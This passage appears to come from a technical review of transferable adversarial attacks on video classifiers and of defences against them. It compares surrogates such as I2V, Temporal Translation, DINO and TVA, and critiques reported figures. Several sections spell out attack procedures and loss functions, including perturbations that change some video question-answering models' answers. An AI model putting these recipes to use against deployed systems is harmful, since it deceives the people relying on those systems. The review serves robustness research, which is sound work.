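|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-local-50 | 81.3 | 60.4 | 75.2 | 64.5 |
| Non-local-101 | 82.2 | 71.3 | 75.8 | 56.3 |
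| SlowFast-50 | 85.3 | 57.4 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| SlowFast-101 | 86.1 | 50.5 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| TPN-50 | 87.1 | 71.3 | 78.9 | 90.3 |
| TPN-101 | 90.3 | 61.4 | 79.7 | 87.3 |

Single rates on UCF-101 are imprecise, but the change in ranking also appears with the other surrogates. The next table averages the 50-layer and 101-layer versions of each design:

| Surrogate | UCF-101: Non-local | SlowFast | TPN | Kinetics-400: Non-local | SlowFast | TPN |
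|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 52.0 | 39.6 | 36.6 | 49.4 | 60.5 | 64.6 |
| ResNet-101 | 65.8 | 54.0 | 66.3 | 60.4 | 75.9 | 88.8 |
| SqueezeNet | 49.0 | 37.1 | 29.7 | 44.4 | 61.4 | 57.0 |
| VGG-16 | 46.0 | 34.2 | 27.2 | 42.6 | 58.4 | 64.8 |
| All four together | 73.8 | 59.4 | 63.9 | 68.6 | 78.1 | 86.9 |

The non-local networks were always more vulnerable than SlowFast on UCF-101, by 12 to 14 points, and always less vulnerable on Kinetics-400, by 10 to 17 points. On Kinetics-400, they were also the least vulnerable to Dispersion Reduction, the older attack that Wei and colleagues used as a baseline. The reversal therefore probably comes from the target networks or the test clips rather than from I2V itself.

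Differences in clean accuracy may explain the order on UCF-101. The non-local networks are the least accurate there and TPN the most accurate, and when the perturbations are made on AlexNet, SqueezeNet or VGG-16, the attack succeeds more often on the less accurate networks. A less accurate network may classify even the videos it gets right by a narrower margin, so a smaller disturbance changes its answer. But the non-local networks are also the least accurate on Kinetics-400, where they resist the attack best. Accuracies there are within 5 points of each other, compared with 9 on UCF-101, so other differences may matter more.

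One such difference is that the Kinetics-400 clips take every other frame, while the UCF-101 clips take consecutive ones. A non-local block draws on features from the whole clip and may be able to recover more information when the frames are less alike. Fine-tuning on UCF-101 could also have affected the three designs differently. One could separate these explanations by changing only the frame spacing for the Kinetics-400 networks and videos.

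Wei and colleagues suggest that TPN is a good surrogate on Kinetics-400 because the dataset contains more motion than UCF-101, and TPN captures motion well while image models capture little of it. But TPN was also the easiest target on Kinetics-400 with every surrogate except SqueezeNet, whereas the same explanation would predict that it resists perturbations made on image models particularly well there.

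The choice of surrogate affects TPN's vulnerability more than that of the other designs. Replacing AlexNet with ResNet-101 raised the success rate on UCF-101 by 30 points against TPN and by 14 against each of the others. On Kinetics-400, it rose by 24 points against TPN, 15 against SlowFast and 11 against the non-local networks. TPN's early layers normally start from an ImageNet ResNet's weights, so they probably closely resemble those of a ResNet surrogate.

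Depth had a smaller but fairly consistent effect. The 50-layer version was more vulnerable than the 101-layer version in 26 of 30 comparisons across the five surrogates, three designs and two datasets. The deeper versions were also slightly more accurate, so it is unclear whether depth itself helped.

### TimeSformer and a 3D ResNet

Naseer and colleagues attacked a TimeSformer and a 3D ResNet with the same perturbations. They conclude that divided space-time attention, TimeSformer's way of comparing patches first across time and then within a frame, is more robust than 3D convolution. Because the two networks start from different accuracies, the fairer measure is the relative loss,

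$$\text{relative loss} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{clean accuracy}}.$$

With DINO as the surrogate, temporal prompts and input diversity, the results in percent are:

| Dataset | TimeSformer, clean → attacked | Relative loss | 3D ResNet, clean → attacked | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | 90.6 → 45.2 | 50 | 79.9 → 32.2 | 60 |
| HMDB-51 | 59.1 → 7.3 | 88 | 45.4 → 10.6 | 77 |
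| Kinetics-400 | 75.6 → 35.8 | 53 | 60.5 → 18.3 | 70 |
| Something-Something v2 | 45.1 → 15.8 | 65 | 26.7 → 12.0 | 55 |

TimeSformer kept a larger share of its accuracy than the 3D ResNet on UCF-101 and Kinetics-400, but a smaller share on the other two datasets. The two models' absolute losses on Kinetics-400 were similar, at 39.8 and 42.2 points.

The ranking also depends on the attack. This table gives the relative losses for all four attacks with DINO and prompts, with TimeSformer first and the 3D ResNet second:

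| Attack | UCF-101 | HMDB-51 | Kinetics-400 | Something-Something v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 33 / 73 | 68 / 82 | 38 / 68 | 57 / 48 |
| PGD | 28 / 21 | 75 / 43 | 32 / 42 | 50 / 38 |
| PGD with momentum | 47 / 50 | 86 / 72 | 49 / 60 | 64 / 46 |
| Momentum and input diversity | 50 / 60 | 88 / 77 | 53 / 70 | 65 / 55 |

TimeSformer lost less than the 3D ResNet in eight of the 16 comparisons and more in the other eight. It did better with every attack on Kinetics-400 and worse with every attack on Something-Something v2. The claim that its kind of attention is more robust therefore holds on Kinetics-400 and has partial support from UCF-101, but it does not hold in general.

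The 3D ResNet may simply be more sensitive to strong noise. FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by the full 16 grey levels, while PGD's steps can partly cancel one another. With the base DeiT and no prompts, FGSM cut the 3D ResNet's accuracy on UCF-101 from 79.9% to 25.0%, but PGD cut it only to 69.9%. The gap was much smaller for TimeSformer, whose accuracy was 75.5% under FGSM and 85.5% under PGD. Randomly adding or subtracting 16 grey levels at every pixel value would show how much of the damage depends on the surrogate's features.

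The surrogates are another complication because they are all image transformers. They split images into patches much as TimeSformer does, which should make TimeSformer easier to fool. That makes its smaller loss on Kinetics-400 more impressive, but its larger loss on Something-Something v2 could come from this similarity rather than from a weakness of attention. Repeating the attacks with a convolutional surrogate would help separate the two explanations.

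Relative loss does not fully correct for differences in clean accuracy. Before the attack, TimeSformer classified about 677 of the 1,500 Something-Something videos correctly, and the 3D ResNet only about 400. Those 400 are probably easier on average, which would make the 3D ResNet look more robust than it is. The bias also favours the 3D ResNet on Kinetics-400, yet TimeSformer still had the smaller relative loss there. Counting only videos that both networks classified correctly would avoid this bias.

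The 3D ResNet also seems to be a weak example of its kind. Naseer and colleagues trained it with TimeSformer's code and default settings, and it reached 60.5% on Kinetics-400, compared with 75 to 80% for the six networks in Wei and colleagues' experiments. A better test of divided attention would compare TimeSformer with its variant that attends to the whole clip at once, using the same training and perturbations.

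### Newer networks, attacked directly

More recent evaluations cover many more architectures, but their perturbations come from video models. In *VCR-Bench*, Plinskiy and colleagues report results for 19 video networks, using a random sample of 100 Kinetics-400 videos and a budget of 8 for attacks that use gradients. The attacks are targeted and run on the network under test. The table shows ten of the networks, with each success rate averaged over all attacks, in percent:

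| Network | How it handles time | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAdaFormer | transformer with layers that adapt over time | 80.0 | 49.5 |
| TSM | image network that shifts features between frames | 63.1 | 54.9 |
| TSN | image network with averaging over frames | 67.8 | 58.4 |
| TPN | 3D convolution at several speeds | 63.1 | 59.6 |
| Video Swin | attention within small blocks of space and time | 74.8 | 62.0 |
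| VideoMAEv2 | transformer pretrained to fill in hidden parts of videos | 84.1 | 66.0 |
| TimeSformer | divided attention | 75.2 | 66.1 |
| UniFormerV2 | image transformer with added video layers | 86.7 | 68.9 |
| VideoMAE | earlier version of VideoMAEv2 | 76.7 | 69.1 |
| R(2+1)D | separate convolutions over space and time | 47.0 | 76.9 |

The most and least resistant of the 19 networks include both transformers and convolutional networks, and the most accurate network, UniFormerV2, is among the easier ones to attack. Plinskiy and colleagues infer that robustness depends less on the broad architecture family than on how a network combines evidence over time. They credit structured or adaptive temporal mechanisms, but TSN, which only averages over frames, is the third most resistant.

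TAdaFormer's lead may partly reflect attacks that stopped too early, and more steps might raise their success rate. Attacks on it took 18.9 steps on average, close to the usual limit of 20 for gradient-based attacks, while attacks on most of the other models took 11 to 16. The differences among Video Swin, TimeSformer, UniFormerV2 and the two VideoMAE models are too small to rank them reliably on 100 videos.

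The averages also mix strong attacks with weak ones. Across all models without a defence, BIM succeeded on 93% of videos, while an attack that slightly bends the picture succeeded on 10%. A network can therefore have a moderate average without resisting a strong attack. This kind of test also doesn't predict how well a network resists perturbations made on another model. TPN ranks fourth in resistance in this test but was the easiest Kinetics-400 target for perturbations made on an image ResNet, although the two studies used different versions of TPN.

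*Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Video Swin with 3D ResNets under nine attacks, again computed on video networks. On UCF-101, after ordinary training, Video Swin lost an average of 79% of its accuracy and a 3D ResNet-18 lost 89%. Most of that gap came from an attack on the border of the frame, which left Video Swin at 40% accuracy and the 3D ResNet at 0.1%. Without that attack, Video Swin lost 85% and the 3D ResNet 87%. On HMDB-51, both networks lost an average of 79% across all nine attacks.

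*From Pretrain to Pain* covers 24 video tasks, also with perturbations made on video models. None of these three evaluations shows how Video Swin, UniFormerV2 or VideoMAE would respond to perturbations made on an ImageNet classifier.

### Shuffling the frames

Many defences change the video before the network classifies it. How well they work depends heavily on whether the attacker computes the perturbation on the undefended network or knows about the defence and includes it in the computation.

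Temporal shuffling, a defence by Hwang and colleagues, reorders frames because video networks often still work when frames are out of order, while a perturbation computed through a video network may work only at its original position. For each position in the clip, the defence picks a random starting frame up to *h*₁ places away, never the original one, and copies *h*₂ successive frames from there. With *h*₁ = 4 and *h*₂ = 3, frames 14 to 16 may end up as frames 10 to 12. The defender repeats this ten times and combines the predictions.

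Hwang and colleagues tested the defence on Kinetics-400 videos that all four networks had classified correctly, so clean accuracy without the defence is 100%. The perturbations came from the video networks themselves, with a budget of 4. For the aware attack they used expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over many random versions of the defence. Accuracy in percent:

| Target | Clean, shuffled | BIM, no defence → shuffled | EOT, no defence → shuffled |
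|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 97.7 | 0.3 → 94.1 | 5.5 → 97.6 |
| SlowFast | 95.9 | 2.3 → 89.1 | 7.9 → 94.8 |
| ir-CSN | 88.1 | 8.3 → 70.3 | 13.2 → 74.3 |
| X3D | 90.8 | 1.8 → 37.6 | 9.2 → 52.2 |

The defense lowers clean accuracy by between 2 points (I3D) and 12 points (ir-CSN). Hwang and colleagues chose *h*₁ and *h*₂ separately for each network, using its accuracy on both clean and attacked videos, so the results are somewhat optimistic. X3D also needed a denoising step, which raised its accuracy under BIM from 37.6% to 76.1% but lowered its clean accuracy from 90.8% to 79.3%.

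The aware attack, EOT, is suspiciously weak. An attacker who knows about the defence can still use BIM, so the best aware attack must be at least as strong as BIM. Yet every shuffled network was more accurate under EOT than under BIM, and EOT was also the weaker attack on undefended networks. The last column is therefore weak evidence of how well shuffling would work against a competent attacker who knows about it.

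In *VideoPure*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested shuffling alongside other defences on non-local and SlowFast networks. In most of their aware attacks, the attacker runs the defence to get the prediction but computes the gradient as if the defence had not changed the video. The first four columns below give accuracy in percent for a non-local network on Kinetics-400 with a budget of 4. "TT" is Temporal Translation. The last column covers perturbations that transfer between the non-local network and SlowFast, with a budget of 16, averaged over both directions and over UCF-101 and Kinetics-400.

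| Defence | Clean | PGD, unaware | TT, unaware | Strongest aware attack | Transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 5 | 5 | – | 32 |
| JPEG compression | 97 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 35 |
| Temporal shuffling | 96 | 86 | 4 | 2 | 33 |
| DiffPure | 98 | 93 | 75 | 54 | 49 |
| VideoPure | 91 | 90 | 61 | 73 | 51 |

Shuffling worked well against PGD but not at all against Temporal Translation, even when the attacker did not know about the defence. Temporal Translation makes a perturbation that works at several positions in the clip, so moving it barely weakens the attack. I2V's perturbations have no order-dependent pattern, so they should also survive shuffling. The last column is consistent with this, as shuffling raised accuracy on transferred perturbations by only one point.

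Plinskiy and colleagues also found that shuffling helped little against BIM. Averaged over their models, it raised accuracy from 5.2% to 5.3% under BIM and from 7.8% to 8.8% under BIM with momentum. It helped more against one attack designed for image and video quality measures, raising accuracy from 9% to 25%, but rotating the frames raised it to 58%.

### Purifying the video

Diffusion purification removes the perturbation with a diffusion model, the kind of generator that Stable Diffusion is. The defender adds noise to the attacked video to drown out the perturbation and then lets the model remove the noise. DiffPure is the established version for images, and Jiang and colleagues ran it with a video diffusion model for comparison. Their own method, VideoPure, works as follows:

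1. Compress the clip into the smaller internal representation that the diffusion model uses.
2. Let the model predict the noise for six steps and add it to the clip. Use the noise predicted for the first frame in every frame, so that it stays consistent over time.
3. Remove the noise in six steps, keeping an estimate of the clean video at each stage.
4. Adjust every estimate so that it moves away from the attacked input, while neighbouring frames remain consistent with the motion in the video.
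5. Classify all seven resulting versions and choose the class with the most votes.

VideoPure takes 8.5 seconds to purify a clip on one graphics card, compared with 37.8 seconds for DiffPure. VideoPure lowered accuracy on clean clips by 2 to 4 points on UCF-101 and by 7 to 9 points on Kinetics-400.

Some of the reported robustness figures are suspiciously high. On UCF-101, the defended non-local network classified 96% of clean videos correctly, 94% under unaware PGD, and 100% under aware PGD. The aware attack raised accuracy above the clean level, evidently by pushing many videos toward the correct class.

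Step 4 may be the reason, because it moves the purified video away from the input, so a change to the input could produce the opposite change in the output. A gradient computed as if the defence did nothing would then have the wrong sign. When Jiang and colleagues removed this step and kept the voting, accuracy under the same attack dropped from 100% to 69%. DiffAttack, which estimates gradients better, also left the full defence with only 63 to 89% accuracy, depending on the network and dataset.

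For these reasons, the lowest accuracy across all attacks is a better guide than the average, which Jiang and colleagues put at 79 to 86%. The lowest accuracies for the two networks were 55% and 63% on UCF-101, and 61% and 66% on Kinetics-400. All these figures are for a perturbation budget of 4. Raising the budget to 16 reduced the non-local network's accuracy on UCF-101 under unaware PGD from 94% to 73%.

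The test with transferred perturbations most closely matches the situation of an attacker who has only an image classifier, although its perturbations came from video networks. In that test, VideoPure cut the attack's success rate from 68% to 49%. Jiang and colleagues mention I2V as an example of a black-box attack but used Temporal Translation in the experiment. Running the same comparison with I2V would need no new method, because both sets of code are public.

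An attacker with an image surrogate could also account for the defence without access to the target, by purifying the perturbed frames with the same public diffusion model and then computing the feature loss on the result. Whether this improves transfer is an open question.

### Compressing the video

Compression discards fine detail that viewers hardly notice, and it may also discard part of the perturbation. JPEG compresses each frame separately. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, it lowered the networks' clean accuracy by at most 3 points but gave almost no protection, including against transferred perturbations.

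Video compression also exploits the similarity between frames, so it might disrupt flickering perturbations more. Kinfu and Vidal (2022), in *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*, tested compression as a baseline defence on 100 UCF-101 videos. It lowered clean accuracy only from 93.0% to 92.6%. Accuracy rose from 0% to about 50% against two attacks that concentrate on the most influential frames, and from 0% to 10% against an attack on the border. It stayed at 7% against PGD confined to a patch and fell from 42% to 40% against colour flicker.

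All five attacks used the video network's own gradients, and Kinfu and Vidal describe no version that accounts for the compression. The results don't show how well I2V would work against compression. Its perturbations differ from frame to frame, so they take more data to store, but they cover the whole picture with changes of up to 16 grey levels.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the network itself. During training, the defender attacks each video and teaches the network to classify the attacked version correctly. In the notation used for the attacks, the network's weights θ solve

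$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} J\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation looks for the most damaging perturbation, and the outer minimisation adjusts the network to withstand it. Kinfu and Vidal did this with a 101-layer 3D ResNeXt, a variant of the ResNet, on UCF-101. They also tried raising the budget gradually from 0 to 12 during training. Accuracy in percent under PGD computed on the trained network:

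| Training | Clean | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 | ε = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Budget of 8 | 64.1 | 39.9 | 23.3 | 13.6 | 10.6 |
| Budget of 12 | 34.3 | 24.8 | 17.8 | 13.5 | 12.1 |
| Budget rising from 0 to 12 | 61.1 | 42.2 | 29.2 | 21.0 | 17.2 |

This defence lowers clean accuracy far more than the others do. Even with the rising budget, clean accuracy fell by 31 points, and the network still failed on more than four fifths of the videos at a budget of 15. Adding a generator that cleans the video first brought clean accuracy to 82% and accuracy at a budget of 15 to 54%, but the attack in that test did not take the generator into account.

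Training on attacks that concentrate on particular frames or regions reduces clean accuracy less. In the test on 100 videos, a network trained on four such attacks kept 92.6% clean accuracy. Its accuracy was 67 to 80% against those attacks and 53% against colour flicker, which it had not been trained on.

Wang and colleagues made adversarial training faster and reduced the accuracy it loses on clean videos. They compute each training perturbation in a single step, and they move the fine detail of each frame to other frames so that the network learns to rely on it less. An added loss term penalizes inconsistent predictions for weakly and strongly altered versions of the same video. On UCF-101, their method lowered the clean accuracy of a 3D ResNet-18 from 51.1% to 44.5% and raised that of Video Swin from 59.9% to 61.7%. Under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, with a budget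 of 16, accuracy rose from 0.8% to 31.3% for the 3D ResNet and from 2.0% to 37.3% for Video Swin. The 3D ResNet took 40 minutes to train, compared with 102 for ordinary adversarial training.

Some of their other figures need caution. On HMDB-51, the 3D ResNet with ordinary adversarial training was more accurate under PGD (26.4%) than on clean videos (15.7%). As with VideoPure, this suggests that either the attack was faulty or the two figures come from different conditions. The AutoAttack results do not have this problem.

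Neither study used perturbations made on image models, but their results put a rough limit on what such perturbations could do. AutoAttack could in principle find any perturbation within a budget of 16, including one made on an image model. If AutoAttack comes close to the worst case, the defended 3D ResNet should classify at least about 31% of videos correctly whatever surrogate the attacker uses. The tests of shuffling and purification don't provide a similar limit, because their defense-aware attacks were often weaker than the unaware ones.

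Whether the protection is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose I2V succeeded on 62% of the videos that Kinfu and Vidal's ordinary network classifies correctly, the average rate for ResNet-101 on UCF-101. That network's accuracy under attack would be about 35%. The network trained with a rising budget would at best keep its full 61% under the same attack, a gain of 26 points, but its accuracy on clean videos is 31 points lower than the ordinary network's. Its overall accuracy would be higher only if attackers had altered more than about 55% of the videos it receives.

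## Image surrogates compared with video surrogates

An attacker without a video model seems to do almost as well against the 3D convolutional networks in these experiments. Attacks that use a good image classifier as the surrogate match the best results from video networks. But most comparisons change both the surrogate and the loss: attacks computed on image surrogates disrupt intermediate features, while those computed on video surrogates mostly use a classification loss. When both use a feature loss, most of the gap disappears. A video model clearly helps when the target's developers built the target from a public video model, because the attacker can then compute the perturbation on nearly the same network.

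### Temporal Translation

*Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation* starts from the idea that different video networks rely on different moments of a clip. The researchers ranked the frames of 400 Kinetics-400 clips by importance to each of six networks, for example by blanking out one frame at a time and measuring how much the loss rose. The rankings correlated only weakly between networks. A perturbation fitted to one network might therefore concentrate on moments that matter little to another.

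The weak correlations don't prove that the networks rely on different moments in a video. In clips with little motion, removing one of 32 frames hardly changes the loss, so the ranking of frames may be mostly noise, and noisy rankings correlate poorly even if two networks rely on the same moments. Comparing two separately trained copies of one network would show how much correlation to expect.

Temporal Translation tries to make the perturbation less dependent on the surrogate's timing. Each update has four stages:

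1. Make 15 copies of the attacked clip, shifted by −7 to +7 frames. Frames that drop off one end return at the other.
2. Compute the gradient of the classification loss for each copy on the video surrogate.
3. Shift each gradient back so that it lines up with the original frames.
4. Average the gradients, giving small shifts more weight, and use the average to update the perturbation.

If *S*ᵢ shifts a clip by *i* frames and *g* is the surrogate, the averaged gradient is

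$$\bar q = \sum_{i=-7}^{7} w_i\, S_{-i}\Big(\nabla J\big(g(S_i(x+\delta)),\, y\big)\Big).$$

This should suppress changes that work only at one position in the clip. For instance, I3D depends most on every fourth frame, and shifting the clip moves each frame through every position in that four-frame cycle.

Small shifts worked better than large ones. With a 101-layer non-local network as the surrogate, the ten-step attack succeeded on an average of 43% of videos with small shifts, 27% with shifts of about half the clip and 23% with random shifts. The researchers suggest that large shifts change the gradients too much.

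Temporal Translation reached an average success rate of 61.6% on Kinetics-400 and 48.6% on UCF-101. Adding translation invariance raised these rates to 63.2% and 52.5%.

### Standard attacks on video surrogates

In the supplement to their I2V paper, Wei and colleagues report ten attacks computed on three video networks. They tested each perturbation only on the four networks of the other two designs. The table shows the average success, in percent, of seven of these attacks. The last two rows give I2V's averages on the same four targets, recalculated from its results for each network.

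| Attack | UCF-101: Non-local-101 | SlowFast-101 | TPN-101 | Kinetics-400: Non-local-101 | SlowFast-101 | TPN-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 29.7 | 40.4 | 53.0 | 41.3 | 46.9 | 58.9 |
| BIM | 7.7 | 9.2 | 17.1 | 10.9 | 11.6 | 18.4 |
| Momentum | 22.0 | 30.5 | 48.3 | 33.4 | 36.3 | 52.1 |
| Input diversity | 6.2 | 11.6 | 14.4 | 10.7 | 11.5 | 21.9 |
| ATA | 5.2 | 8.9 | 15.8 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 11.1 |
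| Temporal Translation | 13.6 | 18.8 | 16.3 | 44.6 | 40.6 | 20.3 |
| TAP | 33.4 | 42.6 | 57.7 | 43.8 | 50.9 | 62.6 |
| I2V, VGG-16, same targets | 30.7 | 36.6 | 40.1 | 61.6 | 53.7 | 50.5 |
| I2V, ResNet-101, same targets | 60.1 | 66.1 | 59.9 | 82.3 | 74.6 | 68.1 |

(The column headings name the surrogate for the first seven rows. ATA disrupts the surrogate's map of which regions matter most, and TAP pushes the surrogate's intermediate features away from their clean values.) The other three attacks succeeded on 7 to 22% of videos.

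I2V with ResNet-101 beats all 60 results from the video surrogates. With VGG-16, it beats most of them but loses to nine, six of which used TPN-101. Video surrogates are therefore not always worse than image classifiers, even with these attacks.

The one-step FGSM also beats the iterative BIM by 22 to 41 points in every column, which suggests that BIM overfits to the surrogate. FGSM's stronger noise may account for part of the gap, but the supplement has no comparison with random noise to separate the two explanations.

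Momentum and TAP both come from image attacks. Momentum raises success well above BIM's with every surrogate, and TAP has the highest rate in five of the six columns. Wei and colleagues' conclusion that transfer methods from the image domain are "not applicable to the video domain" is therefore too strong. TAP's success also suggests that video surrogates work better with a feature loss.

The table also leaves out the strongest version of Temporal Translation. The table's rates for Temporal Translation average 35.2% on Kinetics-400 and 16.3% on UCF-101, far below the 61.6% and 48.6% reported in *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation*. Both papers give the same average rates for momentum, so they evidently report the same set of runs. The higher figures for Temporal Translation probably come from its one-step version, and the lower ones in the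 supplement from its ten-step version.

Averaging Temporal Translation's results over the three surrogates counts each of the six targets equally, so the average is comparable with I2V's usual averages. By this measure, Temporal Translation at its best beats I2V on both datasets when I2V uses AlexNet, SqueezeNet or VGG-16. It trails I2V with ResNet-101 by 13 points on each dataset.

### Fine-tuning the features

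An attacker can improve an existing perturbation by optimising it again at a middle layer of the surrogate. Wei and colleagues did this with ILAF, the fine-tuning version of a method called the Intermediate Level Attack. Let *d*₀ be the change that the existing perturbation causes in the surrogate's features, and *d* the change caused by the new one. ILAF maximises

$$\alpha\,\frac{\|d\|}{\|d_0\|} + \cos(d, d_0).$$

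The first term rewards a larger change in the features, and the second keeps that change close to the direction that already worked against the surrogate. I2V has no preferred direction.

After fine-tuning, attacks from the non-local network and SlowFast still did much worse than I2V with its four classifiers. But on Kinetics-400, fine-tuned attacks from TPN-101 did better than I2V. Wei and colleagues call the whole comparison unfair because their attacker has no video model.

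Wang and colleagues repeated the TPN-101 experiment on Kinetics-400 and added DenseNet-121 as an image surrogate. These are the average success rates against the non-local and SlowFast networks, in percent:

| Surrogate | Attack | Success |
|---|---|---|
| TPN-101 | Momentum | 52.5 |
| TPN-101 | Momentum, fine-tuned | 81.1 |
| TPN-101 | TAP | 67.8 |
| TPN-101 | TAP, fine-tuned | 82.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | I2V | 81.7 |
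| DenseNet-121 | Frame mixing and LCD | 84.0 |
| DenseNet-121 and ResNet-101 | Frame mixing and LCD | 85.5 |

Fine-tuning adds 29 points to the momentum attack without changing the surrogate. This makes the attack practically level with I2V on DenseNet-121, as the remaining gap of 0.6 points is ten successes in 1,600 attacks. TAP, which already uses features, gains only 15 points. Most of the original gap between TPN-101 and the image surrogates therefore comes from the loss, not from the difference between video and image input.

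The best image-based result is still 2.9 points above the best result from TPN-101, but it uses two surrogates. With DenseNet-121 alone, the lead is 1.4 points. The best image-based result was also chosen from more candidates, and using two video surrogates together might improve the video-based result as well.

A cleaner test would apply I2V's loss to a middle layer of TPN-101, SlowFast and the non-local network. It would use the same 60 Adam steps, budget and videos as with an image classifier, and try several layers in each surrogate. If the image classifiers still did better, the difference would have to come from their training or architecture.

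### Why TPN-101 is the exception

Wei and colleagues attribute TPN-101's success to the motion in Kinetics-400, which they think TPN captures well and image models do not. They infer that perturbations made on TPN-101 disrupt temporal information better, and cite TPN-101's higher accuracy as a further sign.

Temporal Translation's results suggest the opposite. Averaging over shifted clips raised the ten-step attack's success on Kinetics-400 by 34 points with the non-local surrogate and 29 with SlowFast, but by only 2 with TPN-101. The researchers concluded that TPN-101 is *less* sensitive to temporal patterns. TPN-101 was also the best surrogate on UCF-101 for nine of the ten attacks, so its advantage does not depend on the extra motion in Kinetics-400.

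Perhaps TPN-101 is a good surrogate because its early layers process single frames, as an image network does. Gradients through these layers may depend less on a frame's position in the clip, which would leave little for Temporal Translation to correct. One could test this by training TPN with ordinary 3D convolution in its early layers and repeating the attacks with that model as the surrogate.

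### DINO against three video surrogates

Naseer and colleagues also compared image and video surrogates, using the image transformer DINO with their temporal prompts. When the attacker could train on the target's dataset, DINO produced stronger attacks than either video surrogate. The table gives the target's accuracy in percent under the momentum attack with input diversity, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The row for DINO without prompts comes from their main experiments.

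| Surrogate | UCF-101: TimeSformer | 3D ResNet | HMDB-51: TimeSformer | 3D ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSformer | – | 41.7 | – | 18.4 |
| 3D ResNet | 74.4 | – | 34.4 | – |
| DINO, no prompts | 64.9 | 43.5 | 23.1 | 16.7 |
| DINO with prompts | 45.2 | 32.2 | 7.3 | 10.6 |

Naseer and colleagues attribute the result to combining image and video representations in one model, but the version with prompts also combines two losses. DINO without prompts is closer to what an attacker with only an image model would use. As a surrogate, it beats the 3D ResNet by about 10 points when attacking TimeSformer and roughly matches TimeSformer when attacking the 3D ResNet.

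Naseer and colleagues then took away the target's training data and labels. They trained the video surrogates and DINO's prompts on either Kinetics-400 or Something-Something v2, and attacked videos from UCF-101 and HMDB-51 with a feature loss. They also added I3D as both a surrogate and a target. Accuracy under attack, in percent:

| Training data | Surrogate | UCF-101: I3D | TimeSformer | 3D ResNet | HMDB-51: I3D | TimeSformer | 3D ResNet |
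|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 | TimeSformer | 35.0 | – | 42.1 | 21.3 | – | 21.1 |
| Kinetics-400 | I3D | – | 75.6 | 47.9 | – | 25.1 | 19.0 |
| Kinetics-400 | DINO with prompts | 13.2 | 63.2 | 41.5 | 8.4 | 22.9 | 15.8 |
| Something-Something v2 | TimeSformer | 38.2 | – | 40.6 | 22.6 | – | 21.0 |
| Something-Something v2 | I3D | – | 78.0 | 45.0 | – | 29.1 | 18.9 |
| Something-Something v2 | DINO with prompts | 18.7 | 62.9 | 42.6 | 10.9 | 21.6 | 16.1 |

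DINO beats the video surrogates in 15 of 16 direct comparisons, but its lead depends heavily on the target. I3D's accuracy on UCF-101 falls from 79.7% on clean videos to 13.2% with perturbations made on DINO and 35.0% with those made on TimeSformer. Against the 3D ResNet on UCF-101, DINO and TimeSformer differ by at most 2 points, which is too small a difference to matter with 1,500 videos.

This is better evidence for image surrogates than the I2V supplement, because the attacks use the same kind of loss. The comparison may still favour DINO if the loss uses each network's final features, because a video classifier's final features are specialised for its own list of actions. Using a middle layer of TimeSformer or I3D might work better.

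The prompts probably contribute little to DINO's lead here, since they hardly helped against TimeSformer without the target's labels and videos. Naseer and colleagues do not report an attack on I3D from DINO without prompts, so it is unclear whether the large effect on I3D depends on the prompts.

### Attacks from open video models

The Transferable Video Attack (TVA), from Lu, Yu and colleagues' *From Pretrain to Pain*, uses public video models as surrogates for the networks that other developers build from them. One of these surrogates is VideoMAE, a common starting point for such networks.

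TVA maximises the sum of three losses on the surrogate's features. The simplest is the L1 distance between clean and attacked features, which adds up the absolute changes. The second is contrastive, which means that it compares matching frames with other frames. If *z*ᵢ is the clean feature vector of frame *i*, *z*ᵢ′ the attacked one and τ a scaling constant, one half of this loss is

$$L_{\text{clean}\to\text{adv}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_i'/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(z_i\cdot z_j'/\tau)}.$$

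Ordinary contrastive training minimises such a loss to bring matching items together. The attacker maximises it, so an attacked frame becomes less similar to its original than to other frames. The other half of the loss swaps the roles of clean and attacked features. Its gradient for an attacked frame points away from that frame's clean features and toward a weighted average of the other frames' clean features.

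The third loss is the LCD-like term for neighbouring frames, which contributes much less than the contrastive loss.

Four of the targets are networks that locate actions in long videos. Three of them use VideoMAE unchanged and train only the parts that follow it. The fourth, AdaTAD, also adapts VideoMAE to the task. The attacks take four steps with a budget of 8, half the usual size, and use momentum. The table gives the targets' scores out of 100:

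| Target | VideoMAE in the target | No attack | L1 loss only | TVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActionFormer | unchanged | 50.4 | 6.7 | 0.1 |
| TriDet | unchanged | 49.9 | 6.8 | 0.4 |
| DyFaDet | unchanged | 49.9 | 7.0 | 0.3 |
| AdaTAD | fine-tuned | 53.2 | 19.2 | 4.1 |

The near-zero scores for the first three targets are impressive but expected, because the attacker has full access to the network that computes the features and lacks only the layers that process them. AdaTAD is a better test of transfer because fine-tuning has changed its VideoMAE weights. This protects it somewhat, but TVA still removes more than 90% of its score. On Charades, another video dataset, AdaTAD's score falls from 36.1 to 6.3.

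The added losses are less consistently useful against models that answer questions about videos. On the MVBench benchmark, TVA changed 42.1% of VideoLLaVA's correct answers, compared with 29.5% for the basic iterative attack. Against LLaVA-NeXT, it changed 52.8%, slightly more than the 51.5% for momentum alone.

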